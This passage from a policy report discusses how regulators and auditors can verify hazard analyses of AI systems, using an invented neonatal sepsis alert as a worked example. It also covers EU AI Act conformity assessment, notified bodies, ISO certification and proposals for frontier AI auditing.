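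Logs of AI tools can also be misleading because they may not contain the text a model received or wrote. By default, the software in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* keeps only digital fingerprints of the instructions it sends to a model and of the replies. A reviewer can use a fingerprint to check whether someone has altered a text, but not to reconstruct it. If an engineer deleted 20 of a model's suggestions, the reviewer would need the original draft to find out which ones. The software also won't produce a PDF or send an email while its checks show errors, unless an engineer overrides the block and writes down why. An auditor with little time should start with those explanations.

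### Auditing the sepsis alert

Suppose an auditor examines the hazard analysis record for the sepsis alert as one hospital uses it. The figures and the hospital's rules here are invented. The control structure shows 12 control actions, such as the program sounding the alarm, the physician ordering a blood culture and the physician prescribing antibiotics.

The auditor first compares the fingerprint of the version in the record with that of the version running on the ward. If they differ, the rest of the audit would concern a program the hospital does not use. Here the fingerprints match, so the auditor moves on to the unsafe control actions. With 12 control actions and four types of unsafe control action, there are 48 entries to check. Of these, 30 describe an unsafe control action and 18 are marked "not applicable".

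The 18 exclusions need the closest reading. The analysts excluded "the alarm stops too soon" on the grounds that an alarm is a single event. But the alarm on this ward switches itself off after two minutes, and a nurse busy with another baby could miss it. The entry conforms to the standard because it gives a reason, but the reason is wrong, and a regulator could not have found this by counting entries.

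The analysis also has 300 trace links (30 + 90 + 90 + 90). Each of the 30 unsafe control actions links to one hazard and three loss scenarios. Each of the 90 scenarios links to its own constraint, and each constraint links to a test.

Software can find links whose targets don't exist. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* does this and also looks for vague wording and unverified references to standards. But a person has to read a link to judge whether it makes sense. For example, a constraint might require the model to detect sepsis some hours before a doctor would suspect it, but be linked to a test of overall accuracy. The test exists and the model passes it, but the result doesn't show whether the model detects sepsis early.

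If the auditor can't read all 300 links, a random sample will usually reveal a widespread problem. If a share *q* of a large set of links is broken, the chance that a random sample of *n* links contains at least one broken link is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. When 10 per cent are broken, a sample of 29 has about a 95 per cent chance of including one (1 − 0.9²⁹). For a set of only 300 links, the chance is slightly higher, at 96 per cent.

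To have the same chance of finding a rarer fault in a large set, the auditor would have to read 59 links if the fault affects 5 per cent of them, and 299 if it affects 1 per cent. Even if all 29 links in the sample are sound, almost 30 of the 300 could still be broken, and one of those could concern a baby's death. The auditor should therefore read every link on the routes to death or serious injury and sample only the others. The auditor also has to choose the sample, because a company that knew which links would be checked could repair only those.

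Finally, the auditor checks who worked on the analysis and whether it was reviewed after the system changed. The team included a neonatal nurse, someone outside the project validated the analysis, and the log records a review after the last retraining. Apart from the mistake about the alarm, the record looks good.

However, the hospital's management has told physicians to follow the alert, and the diagram does not show this order. The team had assumed that physicians were free to use their own judgement. Adding the missing arrow would bring the totals to 13 control actions and 52 entries. The table shows what the four missing entries might contain.

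| Type | Missing unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The management does not order staff to respond to alarms on a ward where they have begun to ignore them |
| Provided | The management orders physicians to treat after every alarm, including when a baby is clearly well |
| Wrong time or order | The order takes effect before physicians have learned which cases the program misses |
| Wrong duration | The order stays in force after an update has made the alarm less reliable |

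Every internal check still passes. All 48 expected entries are present because the auditor calculated that number from the same incomplete diagram. The sampled links are sound because nobody could create a link to an entry that does not exist. The omission also undermines other entries. If the analysts ruled out unnecessary antibiotics because physicians would use their own judgement, that reason was wrong once management gave its order.

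### Finding what the diagram leaves out

To discover the order, the auditor needs information from outside the record, most simply from the people on the ward. One honest answer would probably be enough, so the auditor could ask just a few doctors and nurses, separately and without their managers, what they do when the alarm sounds and whether they are allowed to ignore it.

The NRC's case study indirectly supports such interviews, since the documents often did not explain the operators' actions. The NRC also calls for independent audits of how people carry out a process, because practice can drift from the written design. The Nimrod's safety case, written without the people who flew the aircraft, had a similar weakness. This evidence does not show what share of omissions an interview would find. Staff can describe only what they know, so they might reveal the order but not a flaw in the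 training data. Those who fear for their jobs may not reveal the order either.

A regulator could verify more through re-performance, in which a second team with the same access independently repeats the analysis. NRC calls a regulatory review "yet another round of independent HA" (hazard analysis), and the workshop participants suggested that the agency could do its own confirmatory analyses. The participants' results are the best evidence that newcomers can find serious flaws that experienced teams missed, although the systems analysed were known to have such flaws.

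The second team has to draw its own control structure. If it started from the hospital's diagram, it would fill in the same 48 entries and miss the same order. It would also have to visit the ward, unless the files included a written record of the order. To save time, a regulator could have the second team draw the diagram, compare its arrows with the hospital's, and analyse only those that appear in just one version, instead of repeating the whole analysis.

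A difference between the two diagrams would not prove that the hospital's team was careless, because competent analysts often disagree. The auditor would have to find out which diagram matched the ward. If both teams left out the same arrow, re-performance would not reveal the omission.

A regulator can use planted omissions to test the reviewers rather than the record. It removes several arrows or entries from a copy of a record and asks reviewers to find what is missing. The nearest evidence comes from the NRC seminars, where participants were asked to find mistakes in a set of STPA documents. Thomas and colleagues report that participants could identify and correct common mistakes. But noticing an error on the page is easier than noticing that something is absent, so this only modestly supports the idea.

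The regulator can also use such a test to estimate roughly how many real omissions the reviewers missed. Suppose it plants 10 omissions, and the reviewers find 6 of these along with 9 real ones. If real omissions are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers found about 60 per cent of them, so there were about 9 / 0.6 = 15 real omissions and the reviewers missed about 6. This estimate is very uncertain, because finding 6 out of 10 is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 26 to 88 per cent, which would put the number of real omissions between about 10 and 34. Planted omissions are also likely to be easier to find, because whoever removes an arrow has to know that it belongs there. The method is therefore better for comparing reviewers, or for showing that a review was very poor, than for certifying a record. Whoever runs the test must make sure that the altered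 copy never replaces the original.

An auditor can use incident reports to check the record without relying on what the analysts imagined. For each incident with a similar system, the auditor looks for the entry that covers it. Suppose another hospital reports that a healthy baby received unnecessary antibiotics because a local rule required treatment after every alarm. The auditor would search the record for such a rule, find none, and ask the hospital being audited whether it had one.

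In their first exercise, the NRC participants compared their results with real events in this way and found that they had anticipated problems the designers had overlooked. NRC also wants an analysis to cover lessons from earlier experience. Comparing results with past events works best for established technology. RIL-1101 warns that when products change quickly, less experience builds up on each version. The first hospital to use a new alert, for example, may have no incidents to compare. Incident reports are easier to compare with the analysis when they describe causes in the same terms. Investigators can do this with CAST, an accident analysis method that uses the same kind of control structure as STPA. Gutierrez and colleagues note that doing an STPA makes a later CAST analysis easier.

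Interviews seem the best place to start for a system that could kill someone, because they take little effort and would have exposed the missing order directly. Re-performance takes more effort but can find flaws that staff don't know about. No study appears to have compared all four techniques on the same record. A regulator could run one by giving several teams of auditors the sepsis record with known gaps, assigning each team a different technique, and recording which gaps each team found and how long it took.

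### From the record to the ward

A regulator also has to check that someone has put the constraints into practice. At the NRC, later inspections and tests establish whether the finished system meets the requirements. This works only if the analysts have written requirements that an outsider can verify, so vague constraints hinder this check as well as the review of the analysis itself.

The three constraints suggested earlier for the sepsis alert need different checks. To confirm that the training data exclude tests ordered after a doctor suspects sepsis, an auditor can search the data for those variables. To confirm that the model detects enough cases early enough, the auditor can repeat the test on the version in use. The requirement that physicians order tests on their own judgement is harder to check because it concerns what they do when there is no alarm. The auditor could look for blood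 cultures that physicians ordered without an alarm. If there were none in six months on a busy ward, physicians would probably be relying on the program, even if they had been trained not to.

When physicians act on the alarms, they change the evidence about whether the alarms were right. A baby who gets antibiotics before the blood sample may have a negative culture, so a correct alarm could look like a false one. The hospital should therefore record what the physician knew and did at each alarm, as well as the laboratory result. A small number of infections also limits what the regulator can conclude. If the program detected all of the first 30 infections, its true miss rate could still be almost 10 per cent, and a single ward might take more than a year to see that many cases.

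An inspection's findings can also go out of date quickly, because management could give its order the day after the auditor leaves. The table shows what a regulator could establish about the sepsis alert.

| Aspect | What a regulator can verify | Main evidence | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity to the standard | Nearly all of it, such as the 48 entries, the reasons for exclusions, the links and the signatures | The record, its change history and the logs of AI tools | Whether the reasons are true and whether anyone wrote entries after the event |
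| Adequacy of the hazards and constraints | Particular errors and omissions, but not completeness | Interviews, re-performance, incident reports, and planted omissions to test the reviewers | Hazards that the team and the auditors both missed |
| Implementation of the constraints | Most technical constraints on the day of the inspection, and some human ones | The running version, the training data, repeated tests and observation of the ward | What people do when nobody is watching, and later changes |
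| Results in use | Frequent harms and dangerous events, once there are enough cases | Missed infections, false alarms, treatment records and near misses | Rare harms, the effects of recent updates and cases that nobody reports |

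## Who would do the checking, and with what access

The provider, a private certifier, a regulator's staff, or independent auditors supervised by a regulator could do the checking. Whoever does it needs the right to interview nurses, repeat an analysis or test the model a hospital actually uses, and someone has to pay for the work.

| Who checks | Who pays | Typical access | Who answers for a missed hazard |
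|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | The provider | Everything it holds, but not always what its customers do | The provider |
| A private certifier | The provider, as the certifier's client | Documents and data, with the model itself as a last resort | The provider, though the certifier can lose its authorisation |
| A regulator's staff | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | Whatever the law allows, often including inspections | The provider, while the regulator answers to parliament and the courts |
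| Supervised auditors | Usually the provider, though a common fund could pay | Whatever a contract or the law grants | The provider, though the auditor can lose its accreditation |

The provider stays responsible under all four. Products carry a CE marking to show that they meet EU rules, but the marking does not protect a company from product liability, as Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work for Germany's accreditation body, point out in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*.

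Self-assessment is the cheapest arrangement and gives the checker the most access. But a team that left the hospital's order out of the sepsis diagram would probably overlook it again when checking its own work.

### Which systems providers may assess themselves

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before it goes on sale. Notified bodies, the EU's authorised private certifiers, take part only in some cases. Article 43 of the Act sets out the rules for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and the 2026 amendment changed the rules for regulated products.

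| Type of system | Who assesses it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | The provider or a notified body if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards, otherwise a notified body | Face recognition |
| Other listed uses | The provider alone | The recruitment program |
| Products in Section A of Annex I | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | The sepsis alert |
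| Products in Section B of Annex I | The Act sets no procedure and leaves this to the product's own law | A robotaxi or an AI forklift |

The maker of the recruitment program can therefore approve its own hazard analysis, even though the program may unlawfully reject thousands of people. The Commission can extend outside assessment to such systems, but it must consider whether notified bodies have the capacity to do it. Jacobs and colleagues write that under self-assessment the quality management system is checked only once, with no outside surveillance afterwards.

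The finished standard EN 18286 is not enough for biometrics, because it covers the provider's quality management rather than the requirements for the AI system itself. If the standards for those requirements are not ready by December 2027, makers of face-recognition software will need a notified body to assess it, unless the Commission has issued common specifications for them to follow instead.

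For products such as medical devices, the provider follows the product law's usual procedure, which must also cover the AI Act's requirements. The amendment, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, adds an assessment of the quality management system. The Commission's proposal would also have added this assessment, but it would have dropped the rule that the assessor must always examine the technical documentation. Jacobs and colleagues objected that some products could then have passed based on the company's organisation, without anyone testing or inspecting the AI. The final text requires the assessor to examine both the quality management system and the technical documentation.

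The rules still leave gaps for custom-made medical devices and for updates. Product laws exempt most custom-made devices from outside assessment, and Jacobs and colleagues note that none of the Act's high-risk rules therefore apply to AI in such a device, however dangerous it is. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a system that keeps learning after its release does not need one for changes that the provider described in advance. A provider that described its planned retraining very broadly could avoid a new assessment for years, unless the first assessor objected.

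### How many notified bodies there are

Article 35 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to publish an up-to-date list of notified bodies, but there appears to be no reliable public total of how many have been designated so far. When it proposed the amendment, the Commission named delays in designating these bodies among the problems that could jeopardise the Act's start.

The EU has 53 notified bodies designated under its medical device laws, all of which answered a survey for the Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026). That number gives an idea of the scale a mature system needs. Many of these bodies could take on AI. Under the amendment, bodies that already assess Section A products may also assess the AI in them if the authorities have checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before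 the rules for these products take effect. A single application can cover both the AI Act and the product law if the product law allows it.

These bodies may carry out assessments differently. VDE, a German engineering association that also tests and certifies products, says a planned European standard, prEN 18285, will specify the stages of an assessment and the types of evidence needed for each requirement. Such a standard could, for instance, require assessors to read every "not applicable" entry in an STPA.

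### What assessors may see

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body receives the technical documentation and, where its task requires them, the full training, validation and test data. It can ask for more evidence or further tests, and must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. It may examine the trained model only after all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. It can also enter the premises where the provider designs, develops and tests its systems, and it periodically audits the provider's quality management system.

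With these rights, a notified body could search the sepsis data for misleading variables and repeat the test of early detection. But the annex gives it no right to enter a hospital that only uses the program, so it might never learn that management has told physicians to follow every alarm.

National market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale, have a wider reach. The European Commission's *Article 74* applies their general inspection powers to everyone the Act covers, including organisations that use AI, so the authorities should be able to visit the ward. They also get full access to the provider's documentation and data sets, but they can demand source code only if they need it to assess conformity and have exhausted the other checks or found them insufficient.

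The Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise medical devices and other regulated products built on such models. According to the Future of Life Institute's text, the Office's inspectors may enter a company's premises, copy records and ask staff for explanations on the spot. The Office can also order a company to preserve data, and it may appoint independent auditors to help it. European law therefore already allows a form of the fourth arrangement, but doesn't require the Office to use it.

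### What a management system certificate covers

Many companies will offer regulators and customers a different document, a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. It adds AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, mainly on what auditors need to know and how certifiers plan and carry out audits. This should keep out auditors who can review documentation but know nothing about machine learning.

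Even a competent auditor of a management system checks only whether the company has a process for assessing risks and follows it, not whether the analysis of a particular product found the hazards that matter. Jacobs and colleagues write that a body accredited only to ISO/IEC 17021-1 lacks the competence to assess technical systems. For assessments under Annex VII, Europe's accreditation bodies prefer ISO/IEC 17065, because the work includes examining a product's technical documentation.

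Sampling also makes it easier for a flawed hazard analysis to go unnoticed. If a company has 20 AI products, one of which has a seriously flawed analysis, and the auditor looks at three files chosen at random, the chance of picking the flawed one is 15 per cent. Even then, the auditor may confirm only that the file exists, has the right signatures and followed the company's procedure. The certificate is still useful evidence that someone is responsible for updating the analysis, which a regulator can't learn from the analysis alone.

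### Auditing the leading developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for supervised auditors. It applies to companies whose general-purpose models are at most a year behind the best. Private auditors would verify these companies' safety and security claims and compare their practices with their own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI.

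Auditors would examine the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally. Such an audit could therefore have covered the test machines that Anthropic and its partner wrongly believed were sealed.

The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the audit covers | Position in January 2026 |
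|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors depend heavily on what the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice, and the recommended minimum |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's word | Risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Auditors take still fewer assumptions for granted | All relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
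| AAL-4 | Enough access to rule out significant deception | As for AAL-3 | Not yet feasible |

Depending on the assurance level and the audit's scope, auditors might see a model's internals, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, and the minutes of safety decisions. They would also interview staff. An AAL-1 auditor might accept a written assurance that the sealed test machines had no internet connection, while an AAL-2 auditor might ask for the network settings and question the partner's engineers.

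The scale is better suited to addressing dishonesty than honest mistakes. Neither Anthropic nor its partner was lying about the machines, so an auditor could have ruled out deception and still missed the open connection.

Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically if any of them stops being true. Auditors would occasionally review slow-changing matters, such as safety culture, in depth. They would also conduct reviews after major releases or incidents, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes quickly. Auditors would choose their own tests and criteria, and companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

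A separate non-profit organisation would supervise the auditors. Brundage and colleagues call it an "auditor of auditors" and model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the US. The government would approve the organisation's standards. The organisation could punish bad auditors, for instance by withdrawing their accreditation, and would be well placed to order that a sample of audits be redone.

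Some of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that already assess AI or certify products, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they could gain from a larger market for these services. This is a reason to examine the rules on payment and independence closely, but not to dismiss the proposal, since people who have tried to assess AI companies know best what access they lacked.

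### Outside assessments so far

Most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products, according to Brundage and colleagues. Developers who give more access usually do so under private contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. METR's 2026 review of part of an Anthropic risk report fits this description, although the reviewers disclosed the restrictions on them, including Anthropic's right to veto publication.

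Deeper access can create hazards, as the incidents during tests of Anthropic's models showed. An auditor who runs a powerful model without its usual safeguards becomes a controller in the system, so the auditor's work needs a hazard analysis too.

Governments and companies promised more outside testing in the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, a declaration agreed at a meeting hosted by the French president. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits signatories to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings from their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. If the published material described the evaluators' methods, other teams could try to repeat the evaluations.

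The developers themselves make a weaker promise, to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practices. A company could argue that existing practices include its right to veto publication. The declaration does not specify who chooses or pays the evaluators, or what they may see. It mentions common methods of risk assessment but does not ask anyone to review the hazard analysis behind a test.

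Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the declaration contains no shared risk limits and reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers it too weak. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but Google, Meta, the US and China did not. Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies as signatories, while the Dutch government lists nine of each. The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but omits the company Sakana AI.

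### Trade secrets

Companies fear that auditors will leak valuable information or carry it to a competitor. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems. They suggest showing the most sensitive material only to a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would get a summary, while the board and in some cases the regulator would get the full report.

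They also suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share. This is riskier for hazard analysis, because auditors are largely looking for omissions and can't tell from a summary what it has left out.

Most of the evidence for a hazard analysis is less sensitive than a model's parameters or source code. The sepsis auditor needed to see the control structure, the reasons for exclusions and the log of dismissed concerns, and to talk to the staff. A company could reasonably ask an auditor to read the documents on site, but it would struggle to argue that a competitor could copy the program from them.

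### Finding enough qualified people

Few people know both AI and safety engineering, and regulators compete for them with companies that can pay far more. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's unit for evaluating advanced models had 36 staff in July 2026. The amended Act promises the AI Office adequate resources, subject to the budget, but in October *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported continued criticism of the pace and resourcing of the Commission's enforcement.

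Whether 36 people are enough depends on what they have to review. If each thorough review takes two people three months and the unit does nothing else, it could complete 72 a year. That would cover 15 leading developers that each updated one report every six months. But the same team would need almost 140 years to review 10,000 high-risk systems once, so national authorities and notified bodies will have to do most of that work or review only a sample.

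The skills an audit needs can be spread across a team. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing organisations could subcontract or form consortia. Judging by the NRC's workshops, mixed groups of about four can find serious flaws even when most members are new to STPA. For the sepsis alert, a safety engineer, a machine learning specialist and a neonatal nurse would probably do better than three people who each knew a little about all three fields.

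Some protections for independence make the shortage of qualified auditors worse. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. A two-year ban, for example, would keep a developer's former engineers from auditing while their knowledge is freshest. A narrower rule could bar them only from auditing their former employer and its close competitors, though this might still keep nearly all of them from auditing the leading developers.

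### Auditors who depend on their clients

A certifier that fails too many products may lose business to a more lenient one. Under Annex VII, the provider chooses its certifier (the "notified body") and must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another. This stops the provider from applying to several at once and using the most lenient, but the provider still decides whether to hire the same certifier again.

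Under the 2026 amendment, when a system supervised by the AI Office needs outside assessment, the Commission, rather than the provider, chooses a notified body to do the work on its behalf. The provider still pays the body directly, but the Commission can take the work away at once if the body performs it badly. Regulators could extend this arrangement to other high-risk systems without spending much public money.

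Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and urgent research into other ways of paying auditors. Re-performance, in which an oversight body repeats some audits, would add a deterrent. Suppose an auditor earns €200,000 a year from a client and would lose €10 million of business if it lost its accreditation for approving a file with a serious omission. If the oversight body repeats 1 audit in 20, and the second team has an even chance of noticing the omission, approving the file costs the auditor 0.05 × 0.5 × €10 million, or €250,000, on average, which is slightly more than the fee. If the body repeated only 1 audit in 50, the expected cost would fall to €100,000, and the auditor would profit from being lenient.

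This assumes that the oversight body would withdraw an auditor's accreditation after a single omission, which would be unfair because competent analysts often find different hazards. Looking for a pattern, such as omissions that regularly favour an auditor's largest clients, would be fairer, but it would require many repeated audits and therefore more money.

### The cost for small providers

An audit has fixed costs. A €40,000 audit would take 10 per cent of annual revenue at a company with sales of €400,000, but only 0.1 per cent at one with sales of €40 million. Strict checks could therefore drive out small companies and leave the market to companies with large legal departments.

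The amendment lets small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones called small mid-caps, submit simplified technical documentation on a form that notified bodies must accept. The smallest group may also simplify parts of its quality management system. The companies must still provide the same level of protection, and whether the form achieves this depends on what it leaves out. If it omitted the reasons for excluding unsafe control actions, an assessor could not discover that the sepsis alarm switches itself off after two minutes.

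A company's size is a poor measure of how much harm its product can do, since a five-person firm could write a sepsis alert and a huge one could sell a program that sorts CVs by language. It would make more sense to base the depth of the audit on the worst credible loss and the fee on the provider's revenue, with larger companies paying into a common fund to cover any shortfall.
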